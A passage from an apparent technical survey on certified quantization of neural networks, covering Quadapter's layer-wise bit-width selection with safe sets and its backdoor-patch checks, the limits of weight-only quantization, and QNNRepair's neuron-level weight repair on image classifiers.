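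Proving that the two networks are equivalent in a few small regions does not guarantee that the quantized copy is accurate elsewhere. One flower classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% after quantization, although the copy had passed every check. Matos and colleagues quantize only the weights and biases, and the program still computes in double precision.

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that chooses each layer's bit width according to how much error the layer can tolerate. Quadapter first works backwards from the output, computing for each layer a safe set of values from which the remaining full-precision layers are certain to satisfy the property. It then works forwards, giving each layer the fewest bits that keep its possible values inside the safe set.

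Suppose the rest of the network gives the right class whenever a neuron's value lies between 0.8 and 2.3. If the neuron can take values from 0.7 to 2.1 with 4-bit weights and from 0.9 to 2.1 with 5-bit weights, Quadapter chooses 5 bits. It then moves to the next layer, accounting for the error already introduced.

The experiments used eight networks with one to three hidden layers, trained on MNIST or pictures of clothing. Each network had 250 robustness tasks, and Quadapter solved 1,801 of the 2,000. Most failures were on the deepest networks, where the safe sets for the early layers were too small. A relaxed version allows some neurons, for example a quarter of each layer, to leave their safe sets. It solved 1,874 tasks, usually with fewer bits. On the deepest MNIST network, the average number of bits in each layer changed from 11, 9, 6 and 3 to 8, 5, 4 and 4.

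The relaxed version is still sound because the last step bounds the output of the fully quantized network and checks that bound against the property. The safe sets only guide the choice of bits.

As with CEG4N, however, the copy has quantized parameters but real-valued activations. Quantizing the activations too can increase the error substantially. In a small region of QEBVerif's example network, the largest error is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are too. Each robustness task also concerns only one image, so the bit widths chosen for it may not work for another. Using the larger of the two bit widths in each layer might not work for both images either, because adding bits can make a network lose robustness.

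Quadapter can choose shared settings for several inputs when it checks for backdoors, which are small patches that make a network assign almost any image to a target class. The result of these checks is statistical, not a proof for every image. With 3 × 3-pixel patches, Quadapter found settings for 49 of 50 combinations of position and target class on the smallest MNIST network and 43 of 50 on the next larger one.

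### Repairing a copy that has lost accuracy

*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) changes the weights of an already quantized network instead of its number of bits. It runs the original and quantized networks on a set of repair images and finds neurons that are active in only one of them. It then uses formulas from software debugging to rank these neurons by how closely the mismatches coincide with wrong answers. For each selected neuron, the solver Gurobi finds the smallest weight changes that make the neuron active on the same repair images as in the original network.

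The solver's constraints cover only the repair images, and Song and colleagues evaluate the result by testing its accuracy. Unlike QEBVerif and Quadapter, the method therefore gives no guarantee for a region of inputs, but it works on much larger networks. Repairing ten neurons in the last layer of MobileNetV2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, raised the 8-bit copy's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 65.9% to 70.8%, close to the original's 71.8%.

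The ranking contributed little to that result, since repairing ten randomly chosen neurons gave almost the same accuracy. Repairs can also lower accuracy. In the last layer of a VGGNet classifier for CIFAR-10, repairing the top-ranked neuron raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.3%, but repairing the top five reduced it to 69.0%.
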